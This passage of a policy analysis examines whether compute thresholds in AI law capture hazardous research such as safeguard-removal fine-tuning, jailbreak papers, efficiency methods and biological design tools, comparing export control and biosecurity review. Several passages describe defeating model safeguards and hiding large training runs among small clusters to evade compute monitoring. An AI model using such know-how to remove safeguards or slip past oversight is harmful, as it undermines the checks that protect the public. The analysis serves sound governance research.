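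Someone with the names could run the test, but would have to account for availability, because a free tool gets a more worrying overall score than an equally capable one behind a login. If small tools are released freely more often than large ones, the overall score could make compute look like a worse guide to capability than it is. A fair test would compare compute with the capability score alone. It would also need compute figures, which often don't exist. Epoch AI's earlier dataset of 361 biological models had compute estimates for only 163.

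GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute indicates the capability and risk of these tools, and that still seems right. The Urbina exercise shows that a hazardous project can use very little compute, but it can't show how common such projects are or whether the largest biological models are more dangerous on average.

The index shows that a law aimed at a few large companies would miss many of the developers. The 1,131 tools come from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI, although companies account for a much larger share of the most prominent ones. The field is also growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which gives a slightly lower count of 1,107 tools, reports that developers released almost as many in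 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

### Laboratory skill and materials

A designed molecule or genome can't harm anyone until someone makes it, which takes skill, equipment and materials. Many biologists therefore think that models of any size add little to the danger. Bengio and colleagues agree that AI-generated designs often fail and that researchers have to test them in a laboratory to find the ones that work. They describe the first whole genome designed by a generative model, that of a virus that infects bacteria and not people. Scientists still had to build the designs and test which ones worked.

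Trials with human participants partly support the objection. Most early studies of whether chatbots help people with tasks related to biological weapons found little or no effect, though they were small and soon out of date. Anthropic reported a larger effect in 2025. People using a model without safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet, but the study judged only their written plans.

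*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial led by the research group Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with language models or with the internet alone. Their tasks were harmless stand-ins for parts of dangerous work. About 5% of the language-model group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core series of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. So laboratory skill was a real barrier for beginners in mid-2025. Models have improved a good deal since, and no comparable trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared.

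These trials also tested chatbots with beginners. The person most likely to benefit from a protein-design model already knows how to work in a laboratory and could use the model to have fewer failed attempts. Bengio and colleagues say experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps experienced people or mainly brings in newcomers. The trials can't settle that, and a trial with skilled participants and realistic tasks would run into legal and ethical limits.

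The models can also affect the practical barriers. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders, and Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found AI-generated sequences could get past the screening, which led to better detection methods. OPCW expects automated laboratories to reduce the need for hands-on expertise as they become cheaper and easier to operate remotely. For now, most are in advanced research settings that outsiders would have trouble accessing.

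The difficulty of laboratory work makes both small scientific models and large general ones less dangerous than their outputs suggest. The novices in the 2025 trial had some of the most compute-intensive models in the world and still mostly failed at the laboratory work. If practical skill is the limit, the papers that most deserve a reviewer's attention may be those that make laboratory work easier, and some of them will involve no model.

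## Whether the mismatch is a defect

Attacks on safeguards, efficiency methods and small scientific models mostly fall far below the legal thresholds. That is a fault in the law only if somebody ought to be examining such work. The case for calling it a defect has five premises:

1. Some machine learning papers raise the expected harm from AI.
2. Those papers typically use far less compute than any legal threshold.
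3. Compute is the main trigger for scrutiny in AI law.
4. So most of those papers get no legal scrutiny.
5. They ought to get some.

If the second and third hold, so does the fourth. A defender of the present laws can dispute any of the others, and the most careful defence of compute thresholds bears on the fifth.

### Whether papers raise the risk at all

Expected harm is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by how bad the event would be. A paper raises expected harm if it helps attackers more than it helps defenders. It can do so before anyone has carried out an attack, and the evidence doesn't include any attacks.

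A sceptic can also argue that attackers often find methods on their own and that publication prompts developers to fix weaknesses. This argument is often good for closed models but weak for open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. The premise is only that some papers raise the risk, so a sceptic who rejects it must hold that none do.

### How much rests on chosen examples

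The compute figures come from cases picked for particular reasons, so a random sample of hazardous papers might give different figures. Barnett chose innovations that leading developers had adopted, and people still discuss the Urbina exercise partly because it needed only an ordinary company server.

Most hazardous papers probably fall below the thresholds, because so few projects of any kind reach them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Even if each of the 30 came with a hazardous paper, more than 30 hazardous papers below the threshold would still be a majority. FAR.AI's attack software alone combines more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. Not all of those come from papers or do much damage, but fine-tuning attacks and biological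 design tools add to the number. A project's smaller runs could also add up to more than 10^25 operations, but a typical academic project uses at most about 1/750 of that.

Counting papers, however, treats them all as equally dangerous. A single open-weight release near the frontier might do more harm than a hundred minor jailbreaks, and if most of the danger lies in a few expensive projects, the thresholds cover more of it than the count suggests. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for about 90% of all training compute. A threshold can therefore cover most of the compute but hardly any of the projects. The premise holds for the number of hazardous papers below the thresholds, but their share of the total danger is unknown.

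### Other law that reaches research

The third premise is too broad. Heim and Koessler say that most requirements in a full set of AI rules should not depend on training compute, and in Europe many don't. The AI Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring, education and public services, whatever the size of the model. Its copyright duties apply to general-purpose models both above and below 10^25 FLOP. Compute is the main trigger only for examining general-purpose models for large-scale harm. Hazardous papers could cause the same kind of harm, so the narrower premise is enough for the argument, unless other law already covers those papers.

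Criminal law and tort law (the law of compensation for harm) don't depend on compute thresholds, and Heim and Koessler think they shouldn't. Both kinds of law mostly apply after the damage is done. Serious crimes also usually require proof of what the accused knew or intended, which is hard to show against researchers who publish in good faith. Tort law also covers carelessness, but a court would ask whether the harm was foreseeable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that courts could treat large training compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen serious harm. If a court applied this test to a paper, the six-cent fine-tuning run would wrongly look harmless unless the court gave more weight to the other factors in the Institute's article, such as capabilities and the field of use.

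Biosafety rules cover some laboratory work, but the 2026 US policy leaves out purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. Institutions can also impose their own reviews. The Spiez Laboratory and the journal's editor checked the Urbina paper before it appeared. But the authors had volunteered for at least the first check, which came after the software had produced its list.

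Export control looks more promising because it governs information as well as goods. The US Export Administration Regulations cover "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and sending controlled technology abroad can require a licence. But the regulations exclude published material. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, current to 13 August 2026, treats unclassified technology and software as published once anyone can get them without restrictions on sharing them further. Posting them on an open website is enough, as is sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

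The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a companion rule for work that hasn't been published yet. Its *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* places the results of fundamental research outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that this applies even if no journal ever accepts the work.

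These exclusions favour release over caution. Suppose the university group from the fine-tuning example is American and decides that its modified parameters are too dangerous to release. If it restricts access to them, they can become subject to the export regulations, and the group may have to check whether it needs a licence before sharing them with a colleague abroad. It could avoid this check by uploading the parameters publicly, because the regulations would then no longer apply. The burden may be small, since many items subject to the regulations need no licence for most destinations.

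The rule on fundamental research allows some kinds of review. Researchers who volunteer for a US government review keep the exemption if they release the work in line with its outcome. Reviews to protect patents or a sponsor's confidential information are also compatible with the exemption. A university's own review for misuse is not among the reviews the rule lists. If such a review could restrict publication, the work might fall under the regulations until the university lifted the restriction.

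Two kinds of published material stay under control: certain encryption software, and files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that someone has posted online ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The firearms exception depends on how little work is left for the person who downloads the file, not on the compute used to design the gun. Regulators can therefore write an exception based on how much work reuse takes, though they have written none for jailbreaks or fine-tuned models.

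For a time, export control also had a training-compute threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it exempted published parameters and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. It also exempted closed models built on published ones if the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. Even at its strictest, the rule would not have covered the fine-tuning paper.

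BIS had already said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The replacement, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), drops the control on model parameters and concentrates on chips and remote access to them. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, more computing capacity than about 760 H100s. None of the main changes that Holland & Knight list affects the exclusions for published research. The rule is interim, and its comment period ends on 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

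In June 2026, Commerce used export controls to restrict access to Fable 5 after a jailbreak. The controls gave Commerce power over the company's model, but a published account of the jailbreak would still have counted as published information.

With these corrections, the fourth premise holds in a narrower form. For most hazardous machine learning papers, no law requires anyone to check for potential misuse before publication. Their authors may still be liable afterwards, and a few may work in institutions or laboratories with stricter rules.

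### What the thresholds are for

Heim and Koessler would accept much of this but deny that it shows a defect in compute thresholds. They start with the risk they want to reduce, large-scale harm from general-purpose models. They then ask which models could pose that risk, what to measure to identify them, where to set the threshold, and what duties should follow.

Training compute suits that purpose for six reasons. It is correlated with a model's capabilities, and so with the risk. It is easy to measure. Developers can't easily lower it without getting a weaker model, at least with the algorithms they have. They can estimate it before training starts, early enough to tighten security around the run. A cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data. And it rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and academic researchers, who couldn't pay for such a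 run.

Heim and Koessler admit that the link between training compute and risk is weak. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They therefore want the threshold to trigger only light duties, mainly telling the regulator about the model and testing it. The test results would determine which safeguards the model needs, and a developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Including some harmless models is acceptable when the threshold is used this way.

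The Institute for Law & AI's article reaches a similar position by comparing compute with capability tests. Tests are more informative about danger, but nobody can run them until the model exists. They are also expensive, evaluators can reach different results, and developers can train a model to score well or badly on a known test. The article also stresses that models can gain abilities nobody predicted. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way people measure performance. If the jumps are real, though, a regulator needs a reason to look closely at a large model before anyone knows what it can do, and its training compute provides one.

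On this view, thresholds leave papers out by design. They are meant to identify a few expensive models with unknown capabilities without burdening everyone else. Missing a paper on cheap fine-tuning is therefore no more a failure than exempting a small firm from a rule for large firms.

This is a sound defence of the thresholds, but not a reason to leave papers unexamined. The threshold spares academics because they can't afford to train the models it was meant to find, which doesn't determine whether they can publish something dangerous by other means. The argument from unknown capabilities doesn't apply to papers either. A large model may have an ability that nobody has tested for, but a paper normally states its result, so a competent reader can judge at least part of the danger from the text.

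Heim and Koessler compare training-compute thresholds with the user threshold in Europe's Digital Services Act. The Act requires systemic risk assessments only from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but smaller sites still have duties to deal with illegal content. That threshold is reasonable partly because other rules apply below it, but usually no other rule covers a hazardous paper that falls below a compute threshold.

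The thresholds do roughly what their designers intended, but no other rule is meant to catch hazardous papers. The word "defect" therefore fits the law as a whole better than it fits the thresholds.

### A complaint about models

Some critics think compute thresholds fail even at their intended purpose. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones, and using more compute when running a model can change its risk without changing its training compute. She also complained that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but these problems appear well below either threshold.

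One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 22 times as many parameters. The difference in training compute was only about fivefold by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, because Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. The example still supports her, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* summarised her essay for policymakers. Cohere competes with larger developers and so has an interest in this debate, but the evidence about small models is public. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the limited role of thresholds as a first filter. Both sides agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide which models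 get a closer look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats her criticism and adds distillation and fine-tuning to the ways of getting round a threshold.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball contrasted compute thresholds with US banking law, which applies stricter rules to banks with more capital. Banks generally want to grow, but AI companies already want to cut compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball also argued that if regulators raise the threshold as the frontier advances, it will cover only the largest American companies, which already test their models. If they leave it unchanged, it will gradually cover much of the industry.

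Van der Geest (2025) argues in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* that harm depends mostly on how people use a system. The Dutch tax agency used a simple risk-scoring algorithm to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm discriminated against minorities and low-income families, and its false accusations led to wrongful debts, family separations and suicides, yet it would never have reached a compute threshold. This is a strong reason not to base all AI regulation on compute, but a weaker objection to a law like the AI Act, which combines a compute threshold with rules on public services.

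Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the common argument that new dangers should appear first in the models trained with the most compute. This partly answers the criticism that small models can overtake large ones, because a small model that overtakes an old large model may still be behind the current best one.

Whoever is right, the dispute is about how to choose models. Hooker wants a threshold that moves with each year's models, set at a percentile of their properties, and an index that combines several measures of risk. Neither would select the small, ordinary 8-billion-parameter model in the fine-tuning example, and neither would apply to the written method. Ball wants legislators to adapt existing law and agencies to help write voluntary standards for testing models. Van der Geest wants assessments of how deployed systems affect people, but by then the paper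 has long been public. Even a perfect measure of each model's danger would not cover a new method for removing its safeguards.

### Too many models and still no papers

A training-compute threshold can cover more models than regulators can handle and still cover no papers. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that compute among large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

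| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The figures include models that the law may not regulate. Some will come from Chinese developers who never offer them in Europe or America, and image generators may not count as general-purpose AI. However, the real total above each threshold could be higher, because the database includes only notable models.

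If the forecast is roughly right, the European Commission will have more than five times as many models to supervise as in 2025, but the increase will not include any papers.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast for this version is a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which a regulator could manage much more easily. But as the largest runs grow, solving the problem of too many models this way would put the threshold even further above the compute used in research that costs a few dollars.

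### Reasons to leave papers alone

Some objections to the fifth premise don't concern the design of thresholds. Ball warned that pre-approval of models could slow work on technical standards, because "open science and regulatory regimes tend not to be so compatible". The same worry applies at least as much to papers. Reviewers could delay work that defenders need, and authors might avoid useful topics to escape the paperwork. Hooker points out that governments are short of technical staff, so an official review might be slow or poor. A country that reviews papers also can't stop people elsewhere from publishing the same result.

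These are good arguments against requiring a licence for every paper, but weaker ones against the premise, which is only that some scrutiny is needed. That could be as modest as having one qualified person outside the project read a paper before publication and suggest leaving out a detail or warning a developer first. Researchers writing about hacking agents often acknowledged possible misuse without reporting a countermeasure, which suggests that they wouldn't always take such steps unprompted.

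The case also varies with the kind of paper. It is strongest for papers whose results a reader can use at once and whose damage nobody can repair, such as a method for removing safeguards from open-weight models or a design tool trained on pathogen data. It is weakest for efficiency papers, because their effects are gradual and mixed with large benefits, and a reviewer would seldom have grounds to ask for changes. The amount of work scrutiny takes depends on how many harmless papers reviewers have to read to find the few that matter, which in turn depends on the test used to select papers for review.

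## Whether a compute trigger could be made to fit research

A review trigger is a test for whether somebody must examine research before it is done or published. Compute has some appeal as a trigger, because a group can estimate it before an experiment starts and nobody has to judge the subject. Existing thresholds are far too high to capture most research. A legislator could lower them, count the compute a paper inherits from earlier work, adjust for better algorithms, or add up all the compute an organisation uses for research.

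### A lower line

Barnett's estimates for 36 innovations in language-model training show how much lower a threshold would have to be to cover efficiency research. His six examples are the transformer, AdamW, RMSNorm, FlashAttention, ZeRO and byte-pair encoding (a common way of splitting text into tokens).

| Line (FLOP) | Time on one H100 | Which of the six examples exceed it | How many of all 36 exceed it |
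|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 7 hours | Transformer, AdamW, RMSNorm, FlashAttention | 25 |
| 10^20 | 69 hours | RMSNorm, FlashAttention | 22 |
| 10^21 | 29 days | None | 18 |
| 10^22 | 290 days | None | 12 |
| 10^23 | 7.9 years | None | 7 |
| 10^24 | 79 years | None | 0 |

A threshold of 10^21 operations would be ten thousand times lower than Europe's, but all six examples fall below it. A threshold of 10^20 would catch RMSNorm and FlashAttention but miss the transformer, which has mattered far more than either. Lowering it to 10^19 would also catch the transformer and AdamW, but would still miss byte-pair encoding, which falls just short at 9 × 10^18 operations, and ZeRO, which used almost none.

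Attacks on safeguards are even harder to catch with a compute threshold. The six-cent fine-tuning run used about 1/200 of the compute needed to reach a threshold of 10^19, so the group could try 200 variants and stay just under it.

A threshold of 10^20 operations would also cover much ordinary academic work. Among 2025 language-processing papers that reported their hardware, the median used the equivalent of four A100s. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips perform 10^20 operations in about 56 hours. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days. Over that period, a group with four A100s would stay under the threshold only if it left them idle about 98% of the time.

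This suggests roughly half of the papers with serious experiments would exceed 10^20. The eight conferences that Hao and colleagues studied accepted about 11,600 papers a year. If half of those exceeded the threshold, reviewers would have about 5,800 to read. If only the 49% or so that give full hardware details ran serious experiments, and half of those exceeded the threshold, reviewers would have about 2,800. Both figures are rough because they combine samples from different conferences, and they leave out rejected papers.

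Most of these papers are presumably harmless. Suppose that 1% of all accepted papers are hazardous, or 116 a year, and that they use about as much compute as the rest. A threshold that selects a quarter of all papers would select a quarter of the hazardous ones, so reviewers would read 2,900 papers to find 29 hazardous ones and miss 87. A random draw of the same size would do equally well. If many of the hazardous papers are attacks that need little compute, the threshold would do worse than a random draw.

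No single compute threshold would fit research. Raising the threshold exempts more harmless work but also misses more hazardous papers, and any threshold high enough to exempt a useful share of research would miss the attacks that need the least compute.

### Counting inherited compute

Counting inherited compute would bring in papers that study powerful models but do little or no training themselves. Unfortunately, it would bring in nearly all such papers, hazardous or not. About 85% of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues classified dealt with adapting or running a model, which usually means a model that somebody else trained.

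The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. A threshold of 10^23 would require review of a paper on removing the model's safeguards, but also of papers on how well it summarises hospital notes or handles French grammar. Raising the threshold to 10^25 would exempt all three. No threshold could separate them, because the compute counted for each paper is the compute used to train the same model.

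Pistillo and Villalobos propose more careful ways of counting earlier training, though their aim is to stop developers from avoiding the thresholds. In one of their examples, a developer has a model just below a threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold and make the law apply, but putting the same effort into fine-tuning the old one might not, because Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

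They recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.1 × 10^23 operations, or about $135,000 of chip rental, over two million times what the university group used. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold, treating a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

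Other techniques, such as distillation, save compute by reusing a model in a different way. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold, so regulators might treat a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations as if it had taken 2 × 10^25. They estimate that expanding a trained model into a larger one saves 20% to 76%. Using far more compute on each answer can also replace training compute, by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 for mathematics and coding. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings.

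Corrections of this size matter to a company close to a threshold but make little difference to a paper whose compute is millions of times below one. Even if a regulator multiplied the fine-tuning run's compute by the largest value of every correction, which nobody proposes, the result would be about 2 × 10^22 operations, still 500 times below the European threshold.

### Effective compute

Thresholds also lose their meaning as algorithms improve. One remedy is to count effective compute, which converts the operations used today into the number that would have given the same capability in a reference year:

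effective compute = operations used × r^t

Here r is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since the reference year. If efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10^25 operations done two years after the reference year counts as 9 × 10^25.

The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 came close to this. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it also covered any model whose developer used enough compute to expect "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped the comparison and kept fixed numbers.

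Nobody knows r well enough to write it into a law. Published estimates run from 3 to 60. Three years after the reference year, a run of 10^22 operations would count as 2.7 × 10^23 at the low rate, well below Europe's threshold, and as 2.2 × 10^27 at the high rate, well above California's. A developer couldn't tell from the formula whether the law applied. The SB 1047 draft avoided choosing a rate by referring to benchmarks, but a trigger that depends on benchmark scores is a capability test.

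The adjustment would also depend on the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues found far greater efficiency gains for large models than for small ones, so a single multiplier based on frontier models would exaggerate the capability of the small models that most academics train.

Even with a perfect multiplier, effective compute would describe the model that a group trained for its paper. For efficiency research that model is usually weak, and the concern is what other people will do with the method. A closer measure would be the compute that a method could save somebody else. On a training run of 10^26 operations, a method that makes training g times as efficient saves

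10^26 × (1 − 1/g) operations.

An efficiency gain of 11% saves about 10^25 FLOP, so the trigger would select most successful efficiency papers. A reviewer would also have to predict whether the gain carries over to large models. Barnett suggests linking the cost of developing an innovation to the efficiency gain it brings, but leaves that for future work.

### An organisation's research budget

Counting compute by organisation would catch some papers that used little compute themselves. The transformer paper, for example, came mostly from Google, which would exceed any plausible limit on total research compute. Most of the innovations on Barnett's list came from industry, and a rule covering every paper from a company with a large research budget would probably cover most of those. It could miss the seven from academia, which include FlashAttention, AdamW and byte-pair encoding. It would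 also miss Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the small company behind the toxic-molecule exercise, and many of the universities and nonprofits that publish jailbreaks.

Barnett describes how a regulator could measure such a budget, although his aim is to cap compute use, not to trigger reviews. Each organisation would get an allowance for a set period, such as 10^21 operations a month. A central cloud service could hand out the allowance, or counters built into the chips could enforce it. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 running continuously does about 10^21 operations a month, and four A100s running continuously would exceed that.

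The law would also have to define an organisation. Suppose a university has 100 research groups, each with four A100s in use half the time. Each group performs about 8 × 10^21 operations a year, and the university as a whole performs 8 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^23 operations a year would cover all of the groups or none of them, depending on whether the law treated the university or each group as the organisation.

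California's November 2026 review makes a narrower proposal. According to the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, it recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and that the state be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. The Governor of California describes the second recommendation as a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model can design its own successor without human input. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says that the state could restrict the computing used for automated research if it carried a catastrophic risk. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says that the recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts.

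Compute is a better measure of research by AI agents than of research by people. A person can have a good idea without using more chips, but a company that wants more agents working on its research needs compute to run them. Suppose its agents use a model with 100 billion active parameters and process a trillion tokens in a year. By the 2 × parameters × tokens rule, that takes 2 × 10^23 operations, none of which count as training compute. Requiring companies to disclose this compute would make the agents' work visible.

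The state would need to define automation. An engineer who accepts a suggested line of code is using AI to develop AI, and so is a company whose agents choose and run their own experiments. The same servers may handle customers' requests, so the compute figure would depend on the company's own records. The review proposes that licensed auditors assess developers continuously, and they could perhaps check those records. But an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters. The review suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies to reduce this pressure.

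The proposal concerns what AI does inside large developers. It wouldn't require anyone to read a paper before publication, and a university group publishing a paper on removing safeguards would have no automated research to disclose.

### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went much further in 2025 and drafted an international agreement that combines compute limits with restrictions on certain research. Rahman (2026), who works at the same institute, summarises the limits in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The agreement would ban pre-training above 10^24 operations and fine-tuning above 10^23, and governments would monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would also have to register any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

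The agreement would restrict research because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the compute limits. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett explains that the restrictions would cover work that raises general AI capabilities. They would also cover work on distributed training, which spreads one training run across many sites and could let a developer hide a large run among small clusters.

Rahman tested how well hiding would work by simulating a developer with clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents, linked by ordinary internet connections. DiLoCo methods make this possible by letting each site train its own copy of a model for many steps before exchanging compressed updates with the others. In the simulation, $1.6 million of hardware was enough to reach 10^24 operations within two years. Reaching 10^25 took about $31 million, and 10^26 took $3.8 billion.

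The larger runs were inefficient because each site had too little memory for a model of the right size. The run of 10^26 operations produced a model only as good as one from a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10^25. Rahman extrapolated from smaller published experiments, mostly with pessimistic assumptions about how the methods would scale. Evasion looks affordable at the lower limits and very costly at the highest. Published research on distributed training made even the cheaper forms of evasion possible, which helps explain why the agreement covers such research.

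So a regime based on compute still has to choose research by its subject. A regulator who saw only the number of operations in the first experiments would not think the DiLoCo methods or the transformer were important.

Enforcing the research restrictions would be much harder than enforcing the training limits. A large data centre draws enough power for outsiders to notice, but a small research project doesn't. One cluster of 16 H100s, just small enough to go unregistered, performs about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. That is enough operations to repeat the published experiments behind any one of 35 of Barnett's 36 innovations. At least eight of the original projects used more hardware at once than the limit allows, mostly to test ways of spreading work over many chips. Judging by the published hardware figures, the others could have gone ahead without registering anything.

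Inspectors would therefore have to watch people. Barnett suggests that governments could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. But researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state might keep inspectors out of a classified programme even if it included no banned research. Other governments could not check whether it included any. Few people can currently advance the frontier, which Barnett sees as one advantage because a government would struggle to recruit many of them secretly. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

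The scientific objections are as serious as the practical ones. Few scientists would accept regular government interviews about their unpublished work, and a hostile government could use the interviews to watch its critics. "General capabilities" is also a very broad category. A faster way to multiply matrices would help train a dangerous model, but it would also help forecast the weather and design aircraft. Researchers couldn't always tell in advance whether a project was allowed, and the cautious ones would probably avoid whole subjects. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face First Amendment objections, since courts seldom let the government stop publication in advance.

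Barnett wants the restrictions drawn as narrowly as possible, so that people can still benefit from AI that isn't catastrophically dangerous. A government convinced that further frontier development posed an unacceptable risk might accept severe limits on scientific freedom. The ordinary risk from a jailbreak or fine-tuning paper is a much weaker reason for interviewing researchers. A ban on general capabilities research also wouldn't necessarily cover those papers, because they weaken safeguards without making a model more capable.

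### Where compute could still help

A compute trigger is more useful when the research itself needs a large experiment, as recent efficiency papers increasingly do. Seven of the eight 2024 innovations on Barnett's list used more than 6 × 10^22 operations, while a typical academic project uses at most about 1.3 × 10^22. A threshold between those figures would have selected those seven and spared most university groups. The same threshold would have worked much less well a few years earlier.

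But the sample is small and somewhat skewed. Seven of the eight innovations came from Meta or DeepSeek, the companies whose models Barnett studied. He notes that developers tend to cite their own work, so the sample may be missing methods developed elsewhere with less compute.

If the trend he found continues, the median innovation that uses more than negligible compute will take about 10^24 operations in 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Computing for one such project would cost around $1.25 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Few groups could spend that without planning ahead, so a reviewer could examine the project before it began. A threshold of 10^24 operations would miss only about half of those innovations, but it would miss nearly two thirds of all innovations if a quarter of them continued to use negligible compute.

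A second trigger based on hardware could find some of the innovations that a trigger based on operations misses. Of the nine innovations that used negligible operations, seven ran on chips with a combined rated speed of nearly 5,000 TFLOP/s or more, at least four times the median for language-processing papers in 2025. A rule could require review of efficiency research that uses either a very large number of operations or a very large cluster. It should be limited to efficiency research because a trigger based only on cluster size would also select large projects in unrelated fields.

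A compute trigger would probably change how people do the research. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They might also turn to innovations that take less compute to develop. Researchers trying to avoid a review could do the same, and the trigger would then catch fewer of the papers it was written for.

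## Review triggered by what a paper makes possible

Since 2012, American biologists have had to consider how their federally funded research could be misused. The rules requiring this have never depended on how much computing a project uses. They grew out of a dispute over bird flu. As Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount, scientists altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals, and said the work would help protect public health. Critics thought it created a new danger. Restrictions on publication ended after only a few months, once the scientists had revised their article.

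Under the 2012 policy, a project needed review only if it involved any of 15 named agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. The 2014 policy made universities and other research institutions responsible for checking whether projects met these criteria.

Most biologists could say at once that they worked with none of the agents on the list, so experts had to judge the likely effects of only a small number of projects. A laboratory knows whether it has Ebola virus, and it must register with the government before it can hold the most dangerous agents, so officials know where those agents are.

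Developers know training compute in advance and outsiders can check it, but it measures only the size of a tool. It is less informative than the name of a virus, which indicates what the virus can do to people. A compute threshold is like a biology rule that selects laboratories by their equipment budgets. Such a rule would cover a large cancer centre and miss a small laboratory with a dangerous virus.

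### How biology gave up its list

In May 2024, the US government published a policy with a longer list of agents. The policy also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Reason (2025) reported that September that they had missed the deadline. The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late.

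The new policy covers research with any biological agent, meaning roughly any microbe or toxin that can cause disease or damage, and has no list of agents. The seven effects are nearly the same as those a federal advisory board set out in 2007, but the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

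A list can't include organisms that nobody has thought of, and it may omit some that nobody has made. The new policy explicitly covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. This wider coverage requires somebody to exercise judgement much earlier. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal could have one of the seven effects. If it could, a committee of at least five people at the institution assesses it, and an independent federal body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. That body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. A scientist or institution can lose up to five years of federal life-sciences funding over a false statement.

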